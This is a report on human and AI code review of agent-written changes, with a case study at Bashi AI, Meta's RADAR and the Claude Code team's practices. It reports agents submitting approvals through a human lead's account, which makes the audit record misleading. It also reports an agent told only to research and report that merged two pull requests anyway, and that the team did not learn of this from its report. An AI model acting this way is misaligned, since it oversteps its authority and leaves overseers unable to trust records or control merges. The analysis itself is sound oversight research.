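Reviewers have also treated polish, such as a clear description and a good set of tests, as a sign that the author had thought the change through, because it used to take effort. An agent produces it in seconds. Awan found that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer after agents arrived, and Microsoft's respondents less often found that a description lacked context. Better descriptions help reviewers, but reviewers can no longer tell from them how much work the author did. Some reviewers have noticed this, including a Microsoft developer who used to read less closely when a colleague had a good record and now reviews every change as closely as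 an intern's work. There is good evidence that polish has increased, but much less evidence on whether it misleads reviewers into approving bad code.

Agents may also make different kinds of mistakes. Microsoft's respondents reported more subtly wrong code, and there was weaker evidence of more code that duplicated existing functions. One interviewee said their team merged an agent's fix that solved the reported problem, and only then realised it would have broken how nearly everyone views their mail. A reviewer has to know the rest of the system to notice such a fault. If agents make fewer simple slips and more mistakes of this kind, reviewers will find a smaller share of the defects even if they read as carefully as before. This is a guess, because none of these studies measured that share for agent-written code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that bugs were no more common in the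 agents' merged changes they examined.

The premise with the least evidence is that an AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. It matters because 47% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Suppose an agent checks its own work and removes 60% of the defects, and an AI reviewer then examines the rest. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the author's, it removes 60% of what is left, and 16% of the original defects remain. If it misses exactly what the author missed, it removes nothing, and 40% remain. The real figure is probably in between, but these studies did not measure it. In the Microsoft survey, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, but this does not show whether the agents that wrote the code would have missed the same issues.

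If developers understand less of the code they submit, rubber-stamp approvals could do more harm than they used to. A developer who wrote the code had at least thought about it, even if the reviewer approved it unread. But if a developer submits an agent's code without reading it and a colleague approves it the same way, no person has thought about it. Older studies of thinly reviewed code mostly measured the effect of losing the reviewer's scrutiny, so they may understate the harm when the submitter hasn't read the code either. Agents make up for some of this by running tests before they submit a change, and Awan found small improvements in testing after agents arrived. But passing tests show only that the code does what the tests check, and the same agent may have written both the code and the tests.

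## When the recorded approver did not make the decision

If agents can use a developer's account, an approval in that developer's name doesn't prove that the developer gave it. Agents approved changes from developers' accounts at Bashi AI, a London startup where they also draft the team's reviews. Over two weeks in October 2026, every change that entered the company's main branch had an approval from a second account, as the rules required. For more than a quarter of those changes, nobody can now tell whether a person or an agent decided to approve.

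### Four roles behind one name

Before a change reaches the shared code, somebody has to read it, decide whether to accept it, submit the approval and carry out the merge. GitHub records which account submitted the approval and which merged the change. Colleagues tend to assume that the approver also read the code and made the decision. An approver who rubber-stamps a change has not read the code, and if an agent was involved, the approver may not have made the decision either.

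Suppose an agent reads a diff and summarises it, a developer uses the summary to decide to approve the change, another agent submits the approval through the developer's account, and a script merges the change once the tests pass. The developer's name appears on the approval and perhaps on the merge, but the developer did not read the diff, submit the approval or merge the change.

The effect of using an agent depends on which steps of the review it takes over. If a developer reads the change, decides whether to approve it, and has an agent click the button, the team loses very little. If an agent does the reading, the developer can object only to problems the agent mentions or the developer thinks to check for. If the agent also decides, the record names a person who may have had no part in the review.

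### Why two accounts were supposed to mean two people

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. In a finance department, the person who enters a payment can't also authorise it. In software, this is why authors can't approve their own changes. The rule guards against dishonest developers and stolen passwords as well as honest mistakes.

Hosting platforms can only approximate this rule by checking that the author and approver used different accounts. SLSA's *Source*, part of a security framework for software producers, is stricter. Its highest level requires two "trusted persons", both human, to agree to every change to a protected branch. An early version of SLSA called for authentication that "maps back to a specific person". But even a strong login establishes only who logged in, and an agent that person starts afterwards can act with the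 same access.

The two people that the SLSA standard requires for a change can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers. An agent that submits a change under its own name is not a person, so two people have to review the change. GitHub has a similar rule for its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot for a change, that developer's approval does not count toward the required number of approvals, so another reviewer has to approve it.

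Neither rule has this effect when an agent works through a developer's account. The platform then treats the change as the developer's own and accepts an approval from any other authorised account, which an agent may also be using.

### What happened at Bashi AI

Bashi AI builds software that analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of how a company protects its clients' data. The audit standard calls for companies to authorise, test and approve their changes but does not require two people to be involved. Bashi chose to use approvals from a second account as its evidence.

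The engineering team consisted of Manji, the technical lead, and two software engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. None of the agents had its own GitHub account. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals through Manji's account, and another merged code.

Manji studied all 786 pull requests that the team merged in the repository's first twelve weeks, from 21 July to 16 October 2026. About 84% of them were associated with agents. For each merge, apart from those of a bot that updates outside software, Manji checked GitHub's records for two things:

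- an account other than the author's had approved the exact revision that was merged, and the approval still stood at the time of the merge
- the required automated check had started and finished successfully on that same revision before the merge

Enforcement lapsed at times before 3 October, and many earlier merges failed this test. From that date, all 263 merges into the main branch passed, as expected, because GitHub was blocking any change that did not meet both conditions. Comparing the approvals with saved transcripts of Manji's agent sessions produced a more interesting result.

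| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with signs of agent use | 57 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without such signs | 14 |

In 71 of the 263 merges (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of these, an agent had also worked on the code. GitHub recorded an agreement between two people, although an agent may have acted on each side. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

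From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. Agents also ran or scheduled 310 of the account's 317 merges in that period. Manji found no command for the other seven.

Not all of the 71 approvals were necessarily rubber stamps. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to agents with instructions to review critically, but kept no record of which were which. Where an agent examined the code and would have withheld approval over a fault, the review was real, but it was not the independent human review that a reader of the record would assume. An auditor would most likely take all 71 as the technical lead's own judgement.

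A merge under a person's name does not show that anyone wanted it. In August, an agent that had been told to research and report, and to take no action, merged two pull requests. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

### What the engineers said they read

The other 192 merges relied on the engineers' approvals, but an approval didn't necessarily mean that a person had read the code either. Manji asked both engineers how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One answered 4. The other answered 3, and usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line".

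This engineer also used review agents, which read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then read the findings and the exact text, checked the findings against real data or other evidence, and decided whether to post the review. The engineer said the effort shifted from reading code to making decisions, such as whether to block a change or open a separate issue. The other engineer checked the tests that agents had written and looked for needless complexity.

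Their workload helps explain this. On days when an engineer approved anything, the median number of approvals was 6.5, more than the median developer at Google used to review in a week. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes. Each approval included a written review of 459 to 870 characters, but that length isn't evidence of effort if agents drafted the text. The engineer may have studied the changes beforehand, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

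Neither engineer was sure whether a person or an agent had prepared the pull requests they reviewed from other people's accounts. When asked whether they knew, they answered 2 and 3 out of 5. One said that who prepared a change made no difference to the review.

Both thought review had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. In one case, an agent-built change had passed the automated checks, but one of its tests failed in three of the engineer's five local runs. The author fixed it before the merge. A reviewer who only read the code, or only checked that the tests had passed, could easily have missed the failure. So an approver can skip many lines and still do a substantive review. However, an approver who relies on checking an agent's findings may never look at what the agent overlooked.

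### Approvals with conditions attached

The record can also misstate a decision that the recorded approver did make. On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub stored both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix. The engineer later corrected one of them in a separate pull request.

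In this case, the reviewer had found the problem and decided that the code was not ready, but the record showed an approval. Automated merging makes it more likely that such code is merged too early, because a script may check only for an approval, while a colleague merging by hand might read the reviewer's comment. A reviewer who wants something done before the merge can avoid this by requesting changes and approving only once it is done.

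### How far to trust the Bashi figures

The study covers three people at one company, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, had administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Manji also managed the two engineers who answered the questions, which may have made them less frank. No auditor has examined the evidence. The study therefore can't show how common such approvals are elsewhere.

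It is better evidence that they can happen without leaving a trace in the platform's records. Manji had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in Bashi's own controls shortly before an audit. All 15 matches were correct in a random sample of the approvals that Manji had matched to agents' commands. The figure of 71 is a minimum for approvals that agents submitted, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. Agents may have submitted some of the engineers' approvals too, even if an engineer had made the decision.

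### Who merges agents' work elsewhere

Public records suggest that agents hardly ever merge code, but these records, too, show only who executed a merge and not who decided on it. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools, mostly from mid-2025. Automated accounts carried out 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. In 33 of these, a person had completed a review first, so the automated account was probably carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. Somebody may have set the repository to merge changes automatically once the tests passed, or an agent may have decided alone.

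Chung and Hassan conclude that people still hold nearly all the authority to merge, and they treat the 21 cases as an upper limit on merges that agents decided by themselves. That limit applies only to merges under automated accounts, because they identified agents by account type and name. An agent using a person's login would count as a person, so their method would have counted all 317 merges under Manji's account as human.

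How long a pull request was open doesn't show who made the decision either. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) avoids the term "decision time" for the interval before a pull request closes, because automation sometimes closes it and the records don't show when this happened. In one set of agent-written pull requests, 57.7% of the merged ones were merged within six minutes of being opened. Perhaps nobody read these changes, or perhaps a developer read them in a coding tool and decided before the pull request existed. The second possibility is more plausible because submitters often merge agents' changes themselves. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that submitters merged 77.5% of the agent-written changes that were merged, against 57.6% for human-written ones.

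### When an AI reviewer approves under its own name

Copilot's approval still doesn't count toward the required number of approvals by default, but since September 2026 administrators have been able to change this. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that administrators can make it count across a whole organisation or in particular repositories, and can limit this to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval. Where a team requires one approval, Copilot's can be enough, so a change can merge without any person except its author looking at it.

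This is a marked change from 2025, when GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* described the pull request as a promise that nothing ships "until a person is willing to own it". The author can still be that person, but separation of duties requires a second person. GitHub still advises teams to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, but a team's merge gate will not enforce that advice if the team turns on the new option.

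Some teams have deliberately dropped the second person from code review. *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, by a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object, describes a client's team where a change needs only an AI tool's approval. Anthropic's Claude Code team wants most of its pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

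Such policies give up separation of duties for the changes they cover, but their records can at least be accurate. Copilot's name on an approval shows that it came from an AI reviewer, and since November teams have also been able to identify Copilot's output through GitHub's API (GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026)). An approval under Copilot's name is more useful to an auditor than one under the technical lead's name that the lead may not have given.

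### Remedies

Giving agents their own accounts would make the record more accurate, because their approvals and merges would no longer appear under a person's name. Copilot already works this way, and Manji cites a project that moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem. Bashi planned to do the same but had not done so three days after the study ended. Separate accounts don't restore review by a second person, though. On GitHub, an account that is allowed to open pull requests can also submit reviews, so an agent's approval could still count.

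The merge gate therefore also has to require an approval that only a person can give. On GitHub, a team can name people as owners of every part of the code and require an owner's approval. Agents can still comment, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. Anthropic recommends this arrangement and warns that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's. Anthropic also offers a tool, described in *Claude Approvals*, that lets a team set how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. Manji proposes requiring approval from human code owners but has not tested the rule, and Anthropic's guidance includes no evidence of how well it works.

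Such a rule fails if agents can use the owners' accounts. If Manji had been a designated owner at Bashi, all 71 approvals would have satisfied the rule. The team has to prevent agents from accessing the owners' credentials or changing the merge rules. An agent's note that a person made the decision is not independent evidence, because the agent could write it even if it were false.

Even a perfect version of the rule would not give the approver time to read the code. The 71 approvals came in ten working days, so Manji would have had to give about seven a day while also directing the agents. Without more time to review, a lead in that position might well start rubber-stamping changes that only an agent had examined, even though the record would correctly show who submitted each approval.

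Manji's third proposal is for teams to state what an approval means. One engineer at Bashi said an approval there meant that the approver had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they had read every line. A team could use a different statement for repeat approvals of an unchanged diff, which took one engineer "close to zero effort". Bashi has not tried the proposal, beyond once asking its engineers what they read. To write the statement, a team would have to decide how much reading it expects, and an auditor could then ask whether that is enough. Busy reviewers could still agree to a standard statement as thoughtlessly as they approve code.

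## Which agent-written changes a person should read, and how

If a team wants its approvals to mean something definite, the most defensible policy is to have a person read the changes whose faults would do serious damage, be hard to undo or escape automated checks. Several companies already send mainly such changes to people and let machines review many of the others. But most of the evidence that this is safe comes from those companies, and their figures don't show how many problems a person would have found in the changes that nobody read.

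### Three positions on human reading

The strictest position is that somebody should understand every line before the team merges it. Its supporters argue that people can't take responsibility for code they don't understand, and that someone will eventually have to repair that code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) quotes a developer who would not leave the final review to AI because "my approval puts my name on it".

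One objection to requiring a person to read every agent-written change is that there is now too much code. A more fundamental one is that reading doesn't guarantee understanding. In the experiments with planted defects, people who read short changes in good faith often missed half or more of the faults. The requirement would therefore give less assurance than it seems to, and overloaded reviewers might meet it by rubber-stamping.

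A middle position is to have machines read the code line by line and people judge its purpose and risk. In Anthropic's training material, people ask whether a change does what it was planned to do and whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* leaves style, bugs and tests to Claude, and has people review where their subject expertise matters.

This division works only if machines catch most coding mistakes and people can judge a change without reading much of it. The second condition often fails. The agent's fix at Microsoft solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone views their mail. A reviewer who checked only the fix's purpose would have approved it. Photoroom's *Senior Claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* also objects that by the time an engineer sees the finished code, rejecting it feels like slowing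 everyone down, so an engineer who can only approve at the end is responsible for the change without having control over it.

The most radical position is that people should largely stop inspecting code. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) reports no longer reading it. Bronsdon sets the task and its limits, agents produce evidence that the result works, and another model checks that evidence and refers exceptions to Bronsdon. The argument assumes that evidence from running and checking code is better than a person's impression of a diff, and that most mistakes are easy to correct.

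If an agent has misunderstood the task, however, its code and its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. Bronsdon recommends a review by a model from a different family, which should help if the two models misread different things. Some harm is also permanent, such as a leak of customers' data. Bronsdon makes an exception for truly critical code, but somebody has to recognise which code is critical, and a change to a file that looks unimportant can affect a critical one.

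With that exception, Bronsdon and Anthropic disagree less in practice than it seems. Both would have people examine some changes closely and leave many unread. They differ mainly over how much code is important enough to read.

### Houck and Laycock on what review is for

Choosing which changes to read by their risk of defects leaves out the other benefits of review. Brian Houck of DX and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed about these benefits on a panel and then in print.

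Houck argues that no one learns anything when the review of a diff is automated. Junior developers learn from experienced ones through review, and teams use it to build a shared understanding of their system. Skipping one low-risk review saves a little time, but skipping many may leave a team unable to explain its own software. Houck expects the problems to appear months later, during an outage or a redesign, when nobody remembers why the code works as it does.

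Houck would have AI handle the routine checks so that people can use their review time for judgement and discussion, instead of simply asking them to review more. Earlier research by DX found that developers want to spend only about 7% of their time reviewing. That is 2.8 hours in a 40-hour week, almost exactly what the median developer at Google used to spend.

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) replies that a finished change is a poor place to start teaching or discussing design. A team that wants to compare solutions should do so before anyone builds one, and juniors who are meant to learn how experts think should pair with them while they are still working out the solution. Laycock writes that engineers need to understand "systems, not diffs". Laycock would also turn important design rules into automated tests and keep human review for exceptions.

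Laycock is right that review spreads knowledge late and indirectly. But a design session only teaches people what the team intended to build. Someone still has to find out whether the agent built something else, and reading the code is one way to do that. Pairing also takes two people's time, so a busy team may drop the reviews and never start pairing.

Neither of them compares teams that tried both approaches, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. DX sells measurements of how engineering teams work, and Thoughtworks sells advice on practices like those Laycock recommends. But they agree that people should concentrate on changes that need human judgement. The largest published example of that policy is at Meta.

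### How Meta's RADAR approves changes

Meta uses a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to approve low-risk changes automatically. According to Adams and colleagues, a change must pass a series of stages, and if it fails any of them, it goes to a human reviewer.

1. RADAR checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and changes that need additional reviews. Many AI-written changes come from "runbooks", prepared prompts for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom rejected or reverted them.
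2. A statistical model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. The threshold is a percentile, so P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk. Trusted runbooks have a threshold of P50, other AI tools P20, and human authors P5 by default.
3. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as formatting, added tests or restructuring that leaves behaviour alone, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security problem or unusual complexity disqualifies the change.
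4. Deterministic checks, which give the same result each time they run on the same code, provide a final validation.
5. The change lands, Meta's word for joining the shared code. AI-written changes land after a delay in which a person can still reject them, and each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

Edits that follow a fixed rule, such as replacing one function name with another everywhere, can skip the AI review because people have already approved the rule. When a human author's change passes the AI review, the author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that also meets stricter criteria needs no human review.

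The default threshold is stricter for people than for AI, probably because a runbook does one narrow task repeatedly and has a track record, while a human author could be changing anything. Units at Meta can also set their own thresholds. One has relaxed the risk-score threshold for automated changes so far that it effectively relies on the AI review instead.

When Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, landed 331,720 of them, and was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. It approved about 60% of eligible changes after Meta relaxed the threshold from P25 to P50. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

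Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a fall of 100% would bring it to zero. Houck takes the figure to mean that changes closed 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70% in the median time.

### Why the low incident rate does not settle the matter

RADAR selects changes because they are unlikely to cause incidents, so its incident rate should be low whether or not human review does any good. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% of changes would then cause 40% of the incidents:

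(40 ÷ 90) ÷ (60 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.07

The unflagged changes would have about 7% of the incident rate of the flagged ones, even if people reviewed both groups the same way. RADAR is usually more selective than this and applies several other filters, so selection alone could plausibly reduce the rate to one-fiftieth.

The important number is how many incidents RADAR's changes would have caused if people had also reviewed them, and the reported ratio of one to fifty doesn't show it. Suppose that RADAR's changes cause 10 incidents per 100,000 and other changes cause 500. The ratio would be one to fifty whether human review would have prevented none of RADAR's 10 incidents or five of them.

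The best argument for RADAR, which the example also illustrates, is that human review of such changes may not prevent enough harm to justify the time it takes. If reading each change took 10 minutes, preventing those five incidents would take about 16,700 hours, or more than 3,300 hours per incident. Few companies would use reviewers' time that way when riskier changes are waiting.

A footnote contains more direct evidence about human reviewers. Meta had experts examine every incident, and the footnote's awkward wording seems to mean they judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This supports Meta's policy, but the experts knew the outcome and worked for the company that wanted to automate review. Reviewers of identical code also differ so much in what they notice that it is hard to say what "a human reviewer" would have caught.

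Two details make the safety figures less impressive. The rates are calculated over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't land. If the other changes contributed no reverts, dividing by landed changes alone would raise the relative revert rate from a third to just over a half, and the incident rate from a fiftieth to about one in 31. Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the threshold did not make RADAR less safe, but they give only pooled rates for the whole rollout, so incidents could have risen after the threshold was relaxed without the pooled rates showing it.

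Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are not causal. Meta could get better estimates by sending a random tenth of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers, without telling them that RADAR had passed the code, and counting the serious problems they find. This would be much quicker than waiting for rare incidents, and it would also show what people learn from reading such changes. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable for now, but warn that this could change as RADAR covers more code.

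### How the Claude Code team spends human time

The team at Anthropic that develops Claude Code has made a similar choice for a product that Claude mostly writes. Wang explains that the team tries to minimize human time per change without raising the rate of reverts or incidents. It tracks the number of human approvals and comments on each pull request and how long the change waits for a person. The limit on reverts and incidents matters because saving review time doesn't help if people then spend that time repairing faults.

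Claude runs the tests before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first one's work. Several agents then search for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate security review follows. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the team can switch off a faulty feature or restore the old code.

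According to the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), changes that always need human review include those to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as human approval.

One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions an AI reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

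From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have made about 20% more reverts in total:

2 × 0.6 = 1.2

That is a good result for twice as many changes, but it doesn't show that less human reading was harmless. Claude may have improved over those months, or the mix of changes may have become easier. The team can also deal with a fault by switching off a feature or adding a fix, which may not count as a revert.

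The guardrail also misses much of what human reviewers used to contribute. About three-quarters of their findings concerned maintainability, and code that is merely hard to understand rarely causes an incident or a revert within months. The problems appear later, when people or agents try to change it. According to InfoQ, the team holds that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. If so, a slow decline in its structure might be hard to notice.

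Figures from companies in general are less favourable. Osmani, who later helped write the Claude Code team's account, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Incidents per pull request rose by 243% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Faros AI sells engineering analytics, and its figures don't show that AI caused the increase. But they are a reason for other companies not to assume they can cut human review and get the Claude Code team's results, especially if they lack its tests, staged releases and quick rollback.

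### What AI reviewers find

Any policy that lets people read less code depends on how well AI reviewers find problems. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

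These figures suggest that the reviewer produces many useful comments, but the rise to 54% doesn't show that people became more thorough, because the AI reviewer may have written nearly all of the extra comments. The figures also leave out the faults it missed, and they understate its error rate when engineers ignore wrong findings without marking them. Anthropic published the figures to launch the product, which costs $15 to $25 per review on average. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review costs as much as 12 minutes of it, so the product saves money if it replaces a careful reading but not if the engineer would only have glanced at the change.

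Anthropic's best example is a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have received a quick approval. The AI reviewer found that it would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. This is a good argument for running an AI review on every change. It also shows that a small change can be risky, so a team shouldn't use size alone to decide what people read.

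In March, Anthropic said the tool would not approve changes because that was "still a human call". By November, it offered a set of agents that could approve them if the team's policy allowed it (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Ship*, 2026). One agent reviews a pull request, another deals with failed checks and comments, and a third handles approvals (Osmani, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's models can therefore write, review, repair and approve the same change.

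paddo's objection to the Claude Code team's process is that every reviewer in it is Claude, so all of them may share a blind spot. The previous evidence left open how much this matters, and paddo's logs give a first indication. In five weeks, models from other companies reviewed changes 51 times after Claude had reviewed them. In 45 of those reviews they found at least one bug that Claude then accepted as real, and in 29 they found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files.

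The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, so the sample is smaller than it looks. As paddo points out, authors had sometimes added code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new. More importantly, the results weren't compared with a second review by Claude, which might also have found something the first one missed. When paddo had models write code repeatedly, each tended to repeat its own mistakes, which makes shared blind spots more plausible. But about a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong, so somebody or something has to check them.

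### How AI comments affect human reviewers

Reviewers may read a change differently after an AI tool has commented on it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues studied this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 experts and more than 50 hours of recorded reviewing. Some reviews started from AI-written comments and others from the code alone.

The experts considered most of the AI's findings valid, but reviewers with AI comments concentrated on the places the comments pointed to and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems than reviewers without AI comments, but did not find more of the serious ones. They also saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews.

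Models have improved a lot since then, and a current one would probably point out more of the serious problems. The effect on attention may well persist, because it comes from how people use comments. It could be stronger now, since reviewers have better reason to trust the tool. Spadini and colleagues' experiment was too small to show whether a single comment from a colleague distracts reviewers, and a full AI review covers much more of the code than one comment does.

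For important changes, a reviewer can reduce this risk by reading the code before opening the AI's comments. This makes the two readings more independent, and comparing them shows problems that one caught and the other missed. Reading in this order takes no extra work, although the experiment did not test whether it helps.

### Choosing the changes that people read

A simple calculation can help decide whether a person should read a change:

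benefit of reading = chance of a fault × chance that the reader finds it × cost of the fault

Suppose a change to a payment system has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would cost $50,000, and a reader would find it 40% of the time. Reading the change is worth $200 on average, three times the cost of 40 minutes at $100 an hour. A change to a page's styling might have a 10% chance of a fault that costs $200. With the same chance of finding it, reading that change is worth only $8, even though a fault is ten times as likely. Teams rarely know these numbers, but rough guesses are often enough to tell such cases apart.

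Several organisations' policies and Laycock's advice fit this reasoning. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes another company that uses a language model to label every change as high or low risk.

| Source | Changes that go to a person |
|---|---|
| Meta's RADAR | Open-source code, code under financial-reporting law, anything that fails a stage |
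| Claude Code team | Billing, the automatic updater, files that control automated checks |
| Vercel | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure |
| Laycock | Major design changes, security boundaries, changes with wide effects, unfamiliar parts of critical systems, anything the team doubts |

People should also read changes to the checks themselves. If an agent can weaken a test or edit the reviewer's instructions, passing the review means much less. Osmani's guide describes a command that lets Claude commit and submit a developer's pending work but leaves out changes to the files that set Claude's rules, so the developer has to commit those by hand.

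Risk labels can be wrong in predictable ways. Vercel's classifier uses the title and description as well as the diff, and a coding agent may have written all three. It also treats code behind a switched-off feature flag as low risk. That is reasonable while the flag is off, but someone may later switch it on without further review. Vercel sells services to software developers and benefits from a reputation for fast, automated development, so outsiders should want evidence beyond its own account.

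A team can check its labels by having people read a random sample of the low-risk changes. If they read 300 and find no serious problem, probably fewer than 1% of all low-risk changes have a serious problem that they would notice. (With no cases in *n* trials, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.) If readers notice only half of all serious problems, the limit for all serious problems, including those they miss, is about 2%. Reading the sample also keeps people familiar with code they would otherwise never see, which addresses part of Houck's concern.

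### Practices for the person who approves

Once a change reaches a person, five practices could make the approval more meaningful. The evidence for them varies greatly.

| Practice | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Give the reviewer a specific question | Randomised experiment with planted vulnerabilities | Good for security, weak for other subjects |
| Name one reviewer | Randomised trial at Meta | Good for speed, none for thoroughness |
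| Keep changes small | Observational studies of speed and size | Weak to moderate |
| Test against something outside the diff | Re-run performance fixes and engineers' accounts | Suggestive |
| Set a daily limit | Inference from reading speeds | Weak |

Asking a specific question has the strongest evidence behind it. Reviewers found many more planted vulnerabilities when they were simply prompted to look for security problems, and adding a checklist barely helped further. A useful question names something the change could break, such as "Can one customer open another customer's files?" Writing a new question for each important change is probably better than repeating a standard one that reviewers learn to ignore. The reviewer can record the answer with the approval so colleagues can see what somebody checked, though an answer copied from an AI tool would look the same.

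Naming one reviewer shortened delays at Meta, but the trial did not measure whether named reviewers found more problems. Who is chosen may matter more than whether someone is named. Houck recommends choosing people who know the code but warns against giving all the work to a few experts. The reviewer of an agent's change should also be someone other than the person who wrote the agent's instructions.

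Small changes are easier to read at a sensible speed, but there is no good evidence for any particular size limit. Anthropic's figures suggest that splitting a change would not remove its problems. Its AI reviewer reported an average of 0.5 issues in changes of fewer than 50 lines and 7.5 in those of more than 1,000. That is more than 10 issues per 1,000 lines in the small changes and fewer than 7.5 in the large ones. An agent can split its work with almost no effort, though, so reviewers can reasonably ask for smaller changes whenever each piece makes sense on its own.

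A reviewer can test a change against something outside the diff by running the program, comparing its output with real data or repeating a measurement that the agent reported. Willison (2026) argues that the key skill in using agents is verifying their changes with confidence, and that reading every line is only one way to do this. Willison also describes a tool that posts a link on a pull request so that a reviewer can run that version of the program in a browser. A maintainer who repeated the agent's measurement would probably have caught most of the merged performance fixes that gave disappointing results when Qi and colleagues re-ran them. The engineers at Bashi also thought that their reviews had mattered because of such tests. But a test finds only the kind of fault it checks for, and none of these studies compared reviewers who ran the code with reviewers who only read it.

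A daily limit has the least direct support, but a team can derive a rough one from the time it is willing to spend:

lines per day = hours for reviewing × lines read per hour

At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can read 300 to 600 lines in ninety minutes. That is about four to eight pull requests at the median size of 72 lines in DX's data. The limit should be on lines or hours, because a limit on the number of changes would encourage people to combine them. It should also be lower when a system like RADAR removes the easy changes, since the remaining changes take longer to read.

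The limit helps only if the team decides in advance what happens to changes above it. Those changes can wait, go to another reviewer or, if the risk is low enough, merge with a record that no person read them. If the team expects the same reviewer to approve them anyway, the reviewer will start rubber-stamping after reaching the limit each day.
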